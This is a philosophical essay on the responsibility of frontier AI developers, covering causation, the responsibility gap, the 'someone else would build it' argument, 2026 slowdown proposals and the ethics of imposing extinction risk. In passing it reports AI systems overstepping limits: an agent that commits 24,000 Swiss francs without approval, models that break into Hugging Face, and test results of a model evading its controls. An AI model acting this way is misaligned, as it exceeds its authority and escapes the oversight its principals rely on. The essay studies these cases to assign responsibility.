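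Under their rule, a later act breaks the causal chain if it is "free, deliberate, and informed" and the person acting intends to exploit the situation. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) recounts how Britain's highest court relied on this rule in the case of a man who supplied heroin to a user who then injected himself and died. The court held that the supplier had not caused the death because the user had made his own decision.

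The rule has several exceptions. It doesn't protect someone who threatens or tricks another person into doing harm, because the other person's act is then not free or not informed. Hart and Honoré also made an exception for opportunities that people commonly exploit. In Lipton's example, if you leave your car unlocked overnight in New York and a thief steals it, your carelessness is still a cause of the loss, even though the thief chose freely.

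Providing the means for a crime is harder to classify. If a shopkeeper sells a gun to a man who kills with it, the sale is one of several conditions that were together sufficient for the death. A third work called *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry on John Gardner's website, explains that Hart and Honoré were reluctant to treat such help as straightforwardly causal when the killer could have got a gun elsewhere. The shopkeeper may still be guilty as an accomplice if he meant to help.

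People with a duty to supervise someone may be responsible for what that person does. In *Dorset Yacht Company v Home Office* (1970), young offenders in the charge of a British government department damaged yachts during a trip to the coast. The department could still be responsible despite the offenders' own choices, because it was supposed to be supervising them and the damage was fairly predictable.

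*Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that freedom is the wrong thing to focus on. Courts have held a gunman responsible when the police fired back and killed the person he was using as a shield, although the police acted deliberately and knowingly. The paper prefers Feinberg's principle that the more expectable a later act is, the less likely it is to break the causal chain. On this principle, whether an act breaks the chain is a matter of degree, and the unlocked car and the yachts need not be treated as exceptions.

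### A gun, a recipe and an open-weight model

A company makes a hunting rifle, a dealer sells it lawfully, and the buyer murders his brother. Hart and Honoré's rule clears the company. Feinberg's principle probably does too, since very few hunting rifle buyers murder anyone. But if the company keeps supplying a dealer it knows sells to criminals, a murder is much more expectable, and the company has a much weaker defence on either view.

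A chemist who publishes a recipe for a nerve agent is harder to excuse than the rifle maker, because the recipe has few innocent uses. How much she contributed to an attack depends partly on what was already available. If every university library had the same recipe, her paper added little, although it was still a cause if the killer worked from it. If her paper solved the one step that had made earlier attempts fail, she contributed a great deal.

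An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Suppose a stranger downloads one, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital's computers. He acts freely and knows what he is doing, so Hart and Honoré would clear the developer unless it knew that people commonly misused such models in this way. Feinberg's principle is less favourable to a developer whose tests before release showed that the model was good at hacking.

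The harm should also match the risk that made the release careless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone negligently drops a can of nitroglycerin. It doesn't explode, but it cuts a bystander's toe, and the bystander bleeds to death. Dropping the can was negligent because it might have exploded, so on this test the death falls outside the risk. A developer that failed to check whether its model could help make biological weapons was careless, but that carelessness is not a good reason to blame the developer when someone uses the model to write fraudulent emails.

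A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can cut off a user who misuses it, which makes its position more like that of the department in charge of the young offenders. It can't do this after releasing the weights, so it has to take most of its precautions beforehand. It also has to answer for the decision to give up control, because it would be odd if a company could escape a duty to guard something dangerous by giving it away to everyone.

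### When the AI system is what intervenes

A person who rigs a gun to fire when somebody opens a door has killed whoever opens it. *Causation in the Law*, on Gardner's website, explains that the same is true of any mechanism, however complex, even one that leaves something to chance. If AI agents are mechanisms, nothing they do between the developer's decision and the harm breaks the chain of causation. If they are free and responsible agents, their acts might break it, but the company running them would have had a duty to guard them, just as the department had a duty to guard the offenders. Developers therefore gain little by insisting that their systems make their own decisions. Critics still have to show that the developer was at fault. Someone who rigs a gun to a door usually means to hurt people, and a developer usually doesn't.

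Hart and Honoré accepted that extraordinary coincidences break the causal chain, but they made an exception for events the person expected. If I knock a man down and a tree happens to fall and kill him as he lies there, I caused his bruises but not his death. But someone who lights a fire knowing from the forecast that a hurricane will arrive within the hour is responsible for the damage when the hurricane spreads the fire. A developer that compares its model's behaviour to a freak accident has a weaker case if its tests had already shown the model evading its controls, because those results were a kind of forecast.

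California's legislators have taken a similar position. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) reports that under AB 316, a company or person that developed, modified or used an AI system can't rely on the system's autonomy alone as a defence.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn will cause some harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He assumed that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. A learning machine changes its behaviour in use, so neither manufacturer nor operator has enough control to be responsible for it. In one of his examples, a lift that has been adapting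 to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. In another, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

The argument moves too quickly from a particular action to the harm in general. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if it hadn't properly advertised their dangers. That concession covers much of the criticism of AI developers, who control whether they train and release a model. In another footnote he dismisses statistics, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work well doesn't guarantee that a given lift will. But we don't need a guarantee to judge whether a risk was reasonable. We can judge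 the landowner who sets fire to his field in a dry summer, even though he can't predict where each spark will land.

Yao discusses a similar reply, that AI systems' failures to do what people want are foreseeable as a class even when nobody can foresee the particular failure. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care but thinks it leaves open how to divide the fault. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) raises the same difficulty, since no user, developer, deployer or third party has complete control over an AI agent, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. This is a problem for courts, but it does not mean that nobody is to blame. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the problem of distributing responsibility among many actors is not specific to AI. Courts often hold each of several contributors liable for the whole loss.

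Yao proposes using a log of the user's and the agent's actions to find where the agent departed from its task. In one case, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. He had authorised it to contact people but had never approved a payment of that size, and a court could check a log to see whether the agent had asked for his approval. This method works best when a court can compare a user's instructions with the result.

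*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that has no user, earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. It suggests giving such agents a legal status that would let courts seize their money or shut them down. Maritime law already allows a court to arrest a ship and sell it when the owner is out of reach. Such a status could help victims if the agent had money, but it would be a poor reason to excuse a developer that is still in business.

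Most people don't seem to see the responsibility gap that Matthias describes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants held developers causally responsible even when they thought the AI had played a leading part. When a developer was added to the scenario, participants held the human user less responsible, but their view of the AI changed little. They also judged a developer that had skipped its safety evaluations about as harshly as one that had ignored the results for profit. Matthias could reply that these judgments are unfair to developers, but he can't claim that ordinary ideas of responsibility don't cover such cases.

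### Doing, enabling and failing to prevent

A man who pushes a stranger into a lake does harm. A man who tells the stranger's enemy where she swims alone enables harm, and a man who walks past while she drowns fails to prevent it. All three may behave terribly, but their duties differ in strength, which becomes clear when the right choice is expensive. Most people think you don't have to give up your house to save a stranger's life, but hardly anyone thinks you may drown a stranger to keep it.

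The distinction therefore affects how far a developer can use cost as an excuse. Lost revenue is a weak excuse for continuing to run a model that exposes people to serious danger, but expense is a much stronger one for not helping to stop an attack that uses somebody else's model. Enabling harm falls between these cases, and the duty not to do it grows stronger as the harm becomes easier to foresee and the developer's help becomes more important to it.

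Acts and omissions are sometimes hard to distinguish. If I hold back a lifeguard who is about to rescue a swimmer, courts will often treat me as a cause of the drowning even though I never touched the swimmer. An engineer who switches off monitoring that would have caught an attack has done something similar. Courts are much less willing to hold people liable for merely failing to rescue someone, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three exceptions: people who have a particular status, such as parents; people who have undertaken to help, such as lifeguards; and people who caused the danger.

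The exception for people who caused the peril matters most for makers. If the man walking past the lake had accidentally knocked the swimmer in, he would have a duty to rescue her.

### The lorry driver

In *Moral Luck* (1981), the philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any spectator, even someone sitting next to him in the cab. Williams called what the driver feels agent-regret. People will rightly try to console him, but they would think less of him if he were consoled too easily.

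Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, explains why such a feeling can be appropriate in someone who has done nothing wrong. A responsible person wants to succeed in her own part as well as for things to turn out well, so her own failure hurts in a way that someone else's doesn't. In an example Adams borrows from Thomas Nagel, a rescuer trying to save a person from a fire accidentally drops him from a twelfth-storey window. We expect the rescuer to feel terrible about his own role as well as about the death.

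Adams agrees with Honoré that a driver who hits a pedestrian must stop, call an ambulance and help, even if the accident was entirely the pedestrian's fault. Bystanders should help too, but the responsibility falls "more clearly and more stringently" on the driver. Adams sees this responsibility as an extension of the duty the driver already had to protect people from his driving.

Reiff (2015) goes further in *No Such Thing as Accident*, arguing that we can't find someone causally responsible without also finding them morally responsible. This seems too harsh on the lorry driver. Adams can explain why the driver must help without implying that the driver deserves blame.

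The driver's case supports a general principle that people who contributed to a danger have the first duty to contain it. This is a remedial duty, which means a duty to repair, contain or compensate for an existing harm or danger. Others may still have to act. A passing doctor should treat the child, and somebody else must call the ambulance if the driver is unconscious. If a university had been running OpenAI's models when they broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI would have owed the university more help in containing them than an equally expert rival would have.

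### Before anyone is hurt

The lorry driver's duty to help begins with an injury, but a remedial duty can begin earlier. This matters for frontier AI, whose worst dangers have not yet led to any injuries. If a plumber digs a deep hole in a footpath to reach a burst pipe, he must put a barrier round it before dark, even though digging was reasonable and nobody has fallen in. A passer-by with a barrier in her van should lend it if that is easy. She doesn't have to cancel her evening plans and stand guard, though the plumber may have to. By the test of comparing equally capable people, only the plumber has a special obligation.

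Contribution alone probably doesn't explain this. The shop that sold the plumber his spade also contributed to the hole, and so did whoever taught him to dig, but neither has to guard it. The plumber's contribution differs because it was large and deliberate, and he could see that a hole in a footpath is dangerous. If any contribution were enough, a frontier developer would share its duty with its electricity supplier and every paying subscriber.

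A reductionist would add that the plumber is simply keeping his general duty not to injure people. If he leaves the hole open and someone falls in, he has injured them, whereas the passer-by has only failed to help. This seems right, and it explains why his duty is so much stronger than hers. The duty is still his own, since he dug the hole that would injure someone.

A developer that has trained a dangerous model therefore has a special duty, based on its contribution to the danger, to secure the model, monitor it and warn people about it, even if the model has never hurt anyone. Contribution can't explain why a company should not train the model, because a company that hasn't started has contributed nothing. Any duty not to start must have another source, such as the general duty not to expose people to unreasonable risk. The two duties are connected, because a plumber who knows that he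 will have no way to cover a hole has a strong reason not to dig it. If the danger is human extinction, a developer that fails to contain it can't compensate anyone afterwards.

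## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

A developer can accept that it would be a cause of whatever its model does, as each farmer is a cause when two fires merge, and still defend its decision to build the model. If it stayed out, it might say, a less careful company would build the same thing and everyone would be in more danger. This is the replaceability argument:

1. Someone will build this technology whether or not we do.
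2. The technology will be safer if a careful company builds it than if a careless one does.
3. We are a careful company.
4. Therefore we may build it, and perhaps we should.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that by building carefully and influencing the rest of the industry, the company could leave the world in less danger from AI than it would face "if we didn't exist". In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

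The replaceability argument concerns only the second of these alternatives, in which others build the technology. If nobody else would build it and a company stays out, humanity loses the benefits but also avoids the danger. If others would build it, humanity gets many of the benefits anyway, so a company can't count all the technology's benefits, such as future cures for cancer, as reasons for its own existence. The other builders also need not be authoritarian. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would still be building frontier models.

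According to its abstract, *Replaceable Lawyers and Guilty Defendants* (2017) argues that a criminal lawyer who expects that an equally capable colleague would otherwise take a case acts wrongly if she defends someone who should be punished, even if the defence does more good than harm. One possible explanation is that the defendant would get the benefit of a defence without her, so that benefit can't justify her part in it.

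### What the numbers have to show

Being safer than a rival is not enough to justify building, because a careful company can still raise the total risk by entering the field. Suppose that a rival's model would bring a 14 per cent risk of extinction, and that a careful company building in its place would bring a 10 per cent risk. Entering then cuts the risk by four percentage points, which amounts to 320 million lives on average. But if the company's entry also speeds up the race and everyone spends less time on testing, the total risk could rise to 16 per cent. That is two points higher than if the company had stayed out, even though it is as careful as before.

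The 14 per cent figure holds only if the rival is certain to build. If the chance is only 60 per cent, staying out carries a risk of 8.4 per cent, and entering raises the risk even if it doesn't speed anyone up. With these figures, entering lowers the risk only if the rival is more than about 71 per cent likely to build.

The example also assumes that the careful company replaces its rival, as one job applicant replaces another, but AI companies usually build alongside one another. If both build and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.86), or 22.6 per cent. To bring the total below 14 per cent, the careful company would have to reduce the rival's risk to below about 4.4 per cent. If the two risks overlap, the rival's risk would not have to fall as far, but the careful company would still have to make its rival safer, or protect people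 from the rival's model, to bring the total below 14 per cent.

Amodei's defence depends on this kind of influence, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they compete for the same staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but he is a chief executive describing his own company's influence, and a rival's interest in a practice does not by itself lower the risk of extinction.

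Critics put more weight on the extra speed. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", although he thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy overall. He also argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well. If so, a company that brought those levels forward by a year or two may have greatly increased the danger. He could reply that time is more valuable now than it was in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. That would mean past acceleration did less harm, but the reply does not apply to acceleration today.

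The claim that someone will build the technology anyway is much easier to defend in 2026 than when Anthropic was founded, because several companies are now close to the frontier. It is weaker as a claim about when others will build it, especially if the leading company is the one making it, because nobody else has yet built what the leader has. Dave Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning the race and that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable.

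Amodei says that incidents similar to the Hugging Face intrusion, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. That suggests the difference in safety between careful companies and others may be smaller than the careful ones hope. Nobody can measure any of these quantities well, and a company has an obvious interest in estimates that allow it to continue.

### George and the weapons laboratory

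Some philosophers would object to building a dangerous capability even if building it would lead to a better outcome. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just taken a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that if George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal.

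Utilitarians judge acts by their results, so they will probably tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams objected that this leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". Utilitarianism relies instead on what he called negative responsibility, the view that if I knowingly choose not to prevent a worse result, I am responsible for it. For Williams, the zealous chemist would be doing the research for his own reasons, and George would not be doing it by declining the job, even if his refusal led to a worse result.

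Williams thought that what others will do matters to what we should do. In his other example, a traveller called Jim can shoot one captive, or refuse and let Pedro kill twenty. Williams found the utilitarian answer, that Jim should shoot, more plausible than the utilitarian answer in George's case, and he thought Jim could hardly say that the deaths did not concern him. Extinction is far worse than twenty deaths, so a company that really could prevent it by building AI would need a very good reason to refuse.

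Williams's appeal to integrity also suits people better than companies. Weapons research would violate George's convictions, whereas building AI is what a frontier developer exists to do. The researcher Jacob Coxon's situation is closer to George's. He left OpenAI for Anthropic and then left the industry in September 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Both companies can presumably replace him with someone less worried, but on Williams's view that does not settle whether Coxon should have stayed.

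The philosopher William MacAskill (2014) broadens the appeal of the consequentialist case by arguing that every moral theory should treat making a difference as important. He thinks it is often the dominant consideration in choosing a career. A consequentialist should also count the example a choice sets. Williams dismissed this effect for George, whose decision hardly anyone would notice, but many people notice what a leading AI company does. If a company known for its concern about safety builds frontier models, others may find it easier to believe that responsible people do so.

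#### Whether the argument excuses too much

In most atrocities, someone else would have done the work of any particular participant. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* points out that this doesn't make it permissible to run a death camp, and concludes that Britain can't justify selling arms merely because other countries would sell them. Politicians have claimed that arms sales to oppressive regimes can be permissible if they leave the victims no worse off. James Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* argues that this often fails to justify the sales, partly because an additional seller can push down prices, so the regime can afford more weapons.

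Defenders of careful developers can answer that a typical camp guard makes nobody safer, so their argument doesn't cover him. But it seems to cover a guard who would kill the same prisoners slightly less cruelly than his replacement would, and few people think it is permissible for him to take the job. Whether an improvement justifies an act depends on how large the improvement is and how wrong the act is. Building AI that might kill people is less clearly wrong than killing them deliberately, so a careful developer has a better case than the guard. The developer still needs to reduce the risk by more than a trivial amount.

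People give replaceability some weight when they judge responsibility. *If not me, then who?* (2024) proposes a psychological model in which people imagine replacing someone and ask how likely the outcome would have been to change. The model predicts that people hold someone more responsible the harder that person is to replace. It does not show that these judgments are justified, and it gives little support to a company that says nobody else is as careful, since that company is claiming to be hard to replace.

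### What a developer accepts with the argument

A developer that defends itself by citing its rivals has to show that it is safer than the company most likely to take its place, not just safer than the most reckless one it can imagine. Since the developer benefits if people believe this claim, outsiders need enough access to check it. They also need to keep checking, because a company that was much safer than its rivals in 2023 may no longer be.

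A company that makes this argument also has to try to change the situation it cites. If five companies each say that the other four would carry on without them, each may be right, but together they are the reason the technology will be built. Unlike George, who could not negotiate with the zealous chemist, chief executives can talk to one another and lobby for laws that bind them all. A company that relies on the argument while opposing every workable agreement helps preserve the situation it uses as an excuse.

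If the company could verify that the others had stopped, the argument would no longer give it a reason to build. It might still want the medical benefits or the revenue, but it would have to defend the risk on those grounds. Even while the others continue, the argument gives a company more reason to keep up with them than to get ahead, unless being ahead gives it enough extra influence over safety to make up for the extra speed.

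### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement whose signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures. The signatories wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

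Competition puts pressure on companies to keep building, but it does not make stopping impossible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face intrusion forced the company to pause its own model training. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by competing whatever the others do, although all would do better if they cooperated. A short pause after a frightening incident harms a company much less than falling behind for a year, so it doesn't show that a company could sustain a long pause alone.

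On 12 September, Amodei went further than the July statement by calling for an immediate slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. That commitment responds fairly directly to a company's duty to prove that it is safer than its rivals, although evaluators at one company can't establish how it compares with companies they haven't seen.

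In November, Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems building their successors. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally. The company has therefore accepted some restriction before the law requires one. Eva Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that people outside the company responded coolly to his proposals.

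Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". If a pause is infeasible because some country or company would cheat, that supports the replaceability argument. But if a pause is undesirable even when everyone keeps to it, he has reasons to build that don't depend on what others would do. He cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and adds that if Anthropic stopped believing this, "we would stop", presumably even if its rivals did not. So his position depends more on the claim that careful development can be safe than on the claim that someone else would build AI anyway. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic did suggest in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, though this was not a promise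 to stop if others stopped.

#### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and an agreement to improve products more slowly can look like a conspiracy against customers. Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that on 18 September four consumers sued the three companies and SpaceXAI for agreeing to slow down. They want triple damages and an injunction. Their complaint treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, but it does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

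This puts developers in an awkward position, since a company that has a duty to seek agreement may be sued if it reaches one. But critics doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

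The White House offered a weaker form of coordination. On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. This is some evidence that one company's example can spread, but the accord did not relieve the companies of the pressure to race.

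Antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down on its own or from campaigning for a law that would slow everyone. A developer that has sincerely tried to get such a law passed and failed can more credibly claim that its rivals leave it little choice. Even then, the claim is a better justification for keeping pace with rivals than for staying ahead of them.

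## Imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it

Even a developer whose rivals leave it little choice may be exposing billions of people to a danger they never accepted. Those people clearly have a complaint if the harm occurs, but it is less obvious that the developer has wronged anyone if everyone survives.

### Russian roulette and toast

In *The Realm of Rights*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) imagines playing Russian roulette on a man who never finds out. She pulls the trigger, and the chamber is empty. Thomson thinks this does him no harm, even if he would have preferred a bruise to the chance of death. Rowe also argues, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, that attempts to treat risk as a kind of harm fail.

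Thomson still thinks it is wrong to play, because playing imposes a high risk of death and nothing in the circumstances justifies that. She doesn't think we need to add that it infringes the man's rights. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, thinks the game does infringe his rights, because it has the usual signs of an infringement: no amount of enjoyment could justify it, a bystander may use force to stop it, and the state may punish the player even if nobody is hurt.

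This right is hard to define. A right against every risk would forbid driving, since any driver might kill a pedestrian. It would even forbid making toast, which has a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, in a 2012 survey of the literature, call this the problem of paralysis. But if people had no right against risk at all, the roulette player would infringe no right unless the gun fired.

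An obvious solution is a right against risks above some threshold, but Smith describes two problems with it. Suppose someone loads one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random and fires it at you. Your chance of death is one in 600,000, which may well fall below the threshold, but you could still object. A threshold also seems to reward spreading a risk across more people. A landowner could dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would face a one-in-a-thousand chance of poisoning, or in a river, where a million people downstream would each face a one-in-a-million chance. A threshold between those figures would protect only the neighbour, although dumping the chemical in the river has about a 63 per cent chance of poisoning somebody. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that the problem seems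 fatal to any right against risk unless someone can adequately explain the threshold.

Smith's own solution is to consider whether the harm would need a special explanation. If one of the 100,000 revolvers kills you, no special explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be in one of them. If making toast kills a neighbour, we look for a cause such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. On this view, people have a right not to be exposed to harms that would be a fairly normal result of someone else's actions.

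Two experts could agree that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction and still disagree about whether extinction would be a normal result of training it. If extinction would take a long series of freak accidents, training the model is more like making toast. It is more like playing Russian roulette with many revolvers if a system much more capable than people would tend to pursue aims its makers never intended. This uncertainty should give the developer little reassurance, because a 1 per cent risk is also far above any threshold low enough to protect people from ordinary Russian roulette with a few dozen revolvers.

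### A fair system of risks

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks when it may be overridden. Requiring everyone's actual consent would let any person exposed to a risk veto ordinary activities, such as driving through a town or heating a house with coal. Simply comparing total benefits with total risks is too permissive, because it would allow a factory to endanger its neighbours for the profit of people who live far away.

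Hansson therefore looks at the whole system of risks in which a person lives. You and other drivers expose each other to risk. You may live near a factory whose product you never use, while people near another factory bear the risk of making something you do use. Hansson holds that others may expose you to a risk only if it belongs to a system that works to your advantage and gives you a fair share of the benefits. He adds the fairness condition to rule out a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and lives only slightly better than it would outside society.

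Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. The developers would die with everyone else, so everyone bears the same risk, but almost nobody imposes a comparable risk on the developers in return. The benefits would also be very unequal unless someone arranged to share them. A farmer in Bolivia would face the same chance of extinction as a shareholder in a company that might become the most valuable in history. To satisfy Hansson, the company would have to show that the farmer benefits enough to make the risk worthwhile for her, and that her share is fair.

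### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

Contractualists also want a justification that each person could accept. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that this rules out adding up small complaints from many people. On this view, we should save one person's life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache.

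Rüger takes an example from the philosopher Johann Frick to show how contractualists disagree about risk. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with one paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete protection and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about 1,000 children would die.

Frick uses an ex ante test, which judges a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. If a life in full health is worth 10 and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, each child's prospects are worth 9.99 with the riskier vaccine and 8 with the one that paralyses. We should therefore choose the riskier one, and we can tell every family that we did what was best for their child as far as anyone knew. Under an ex post test, we compare the people who end up worst off with each vaccine. A dead child has a stronger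 complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so we should choose the vaccine that paralyses. Scanlon originally preferred the ex post test but later changed his position, crediting Frick.

The ex post test seems to prohibit many valuable activities. If enough planes fly, one will eventually crash into somebody's house, and the occupant's complaint will be stronger than any traveller's complaint about having to take the train instead. *The Luckless and the Doomed* accepts that this is a problem but maintains that the test is still worth considering.

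Rüger objects to the ex ante test with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must choose whether he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but leave the hostages disfigured. If you refuse to choose, he will kill them all. If you can see that a woman named Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will tell you to save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak box, so each has slightly better prospects if the villain shoots at that box. Under Frick's test, you should then let the person in the weak box die. Rüger can't see why hiding who is in the weak box should make such a difference.

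### A 1 per cent risk of extinction

Suppose that training a model carries a 1 per cent risk of killing all eight billion people. That is 80 million deaths on average, and each person has a 1 per cent chance of dying. Suppose also that, if all goes well, the model will greatly benefit everyone, for example by providing cures for common diseases.

Under the ex ante test, this gamble could be justified. A woman who can expect to live another 40 years loses about five months on average from a 1 per cent chance of immediate death. If the new medicines would give her a year, she gains from the gamble. A child with 75 years ahead of him loses nine months on average, so he needs larger benefits. For someone with a terminal illness, the gamble may be excellent.

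But the case of the sick person also reveals a weakness in the test. Suppose the model's only benefit is a 20 per cent chance of curing one dying man, and it exposes each of the other eight billion people to a 1 per cent chance of death. He gains far more than any one of them loses, and contractualists don't add up their losses. If contractualists compare only the strongest claims, they have to let the company accept 80 million expected deaths to give him that chance. They could avoid this by giving more weight to claims against being endangered than to claims to be helped, as most people do. They could also allow some adding up. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) describes a view called partial aggregation, which lets many fairly serious harms outweigh a graver one but never lets trivial harms do so. Defenders of this view would have to decide whether a 1 per cent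 chance of death counts as a small complaint or as part of a very grave one.

The ex post test is harder to apply here than in the vaccine case. The children's fates were independent, so it was practically certain that some would die. With extinction there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 1 per cent chance that everybody does. Defenders of the test could consider only the worst possible outcome, however unlikely, but then they would have to forbid any experiment with a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe. If they instead discount each person's complaint for the 99 per cent chance that no one dies, they reach much the same answer as Frick, because everyone shares the same fate.

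*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third test, which discounts complaints only for objective risk, not for our ignorance. This could matter greatly for AI, because when a company decides to deploy a model, it may already be settled whether the model will turn on people, and the 1 per cent may reflect only our ignorance. If so, complaints against deploying a model that really is lethal would keep nearly their full strength. The test may correctly describe what people could complain about, but the company can't use it to decide whether to deploy, because it doesn't know which kind of model it has.

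#### What extinction removes

The figure of 80 million deaths is an average and would never be the actual death toll. Hansson says averages are a good guide when a rule covers many similar decisions, as with seat belts, because good and bad luck even out. He gives nuclear war as an example of an event too extreme to even out. Extinction is another, because no later decisions would be left to include in the average.

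Extinction also rules out compensation, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Payment cannot bring back a pedestrian killed by a driver, but the driver's insurer can support her children. Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that compensating victims is likely to be an important part of any compromise that allows useful but risky activities. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what anyone could realistically repair.

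People can't opt out of a risk that could kill everyone, whereas someone who fears flying can take a train, and someone who fears a nuclear power station can at least try to move. Much of aviation's safety record comes from investigating crashes, but nobody would survive this disaster to investigate it, punish the company or change the rules. The company therefore can't justify the risk by promising to learn from its mistakes.

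#### Future people

If future people count, the expected loss of life is much larger. At 130 million births a year, about 13 billion people would be born in the next century. A 1 per cent chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 130 million of those lives, in addition to 80 million among people alive now. Over ten thousand years, the expected loss of future lives would be 13 billion.

Counting future people also weakens the case for haste. A cure that arrives ten years late is a disaster for people who die in the meantime but makes little difference to someone born in 2200. If ten years of extra research would cut the risk from 1 per cent to half a per cent, people in later centuries would gain a great deal from the delay.

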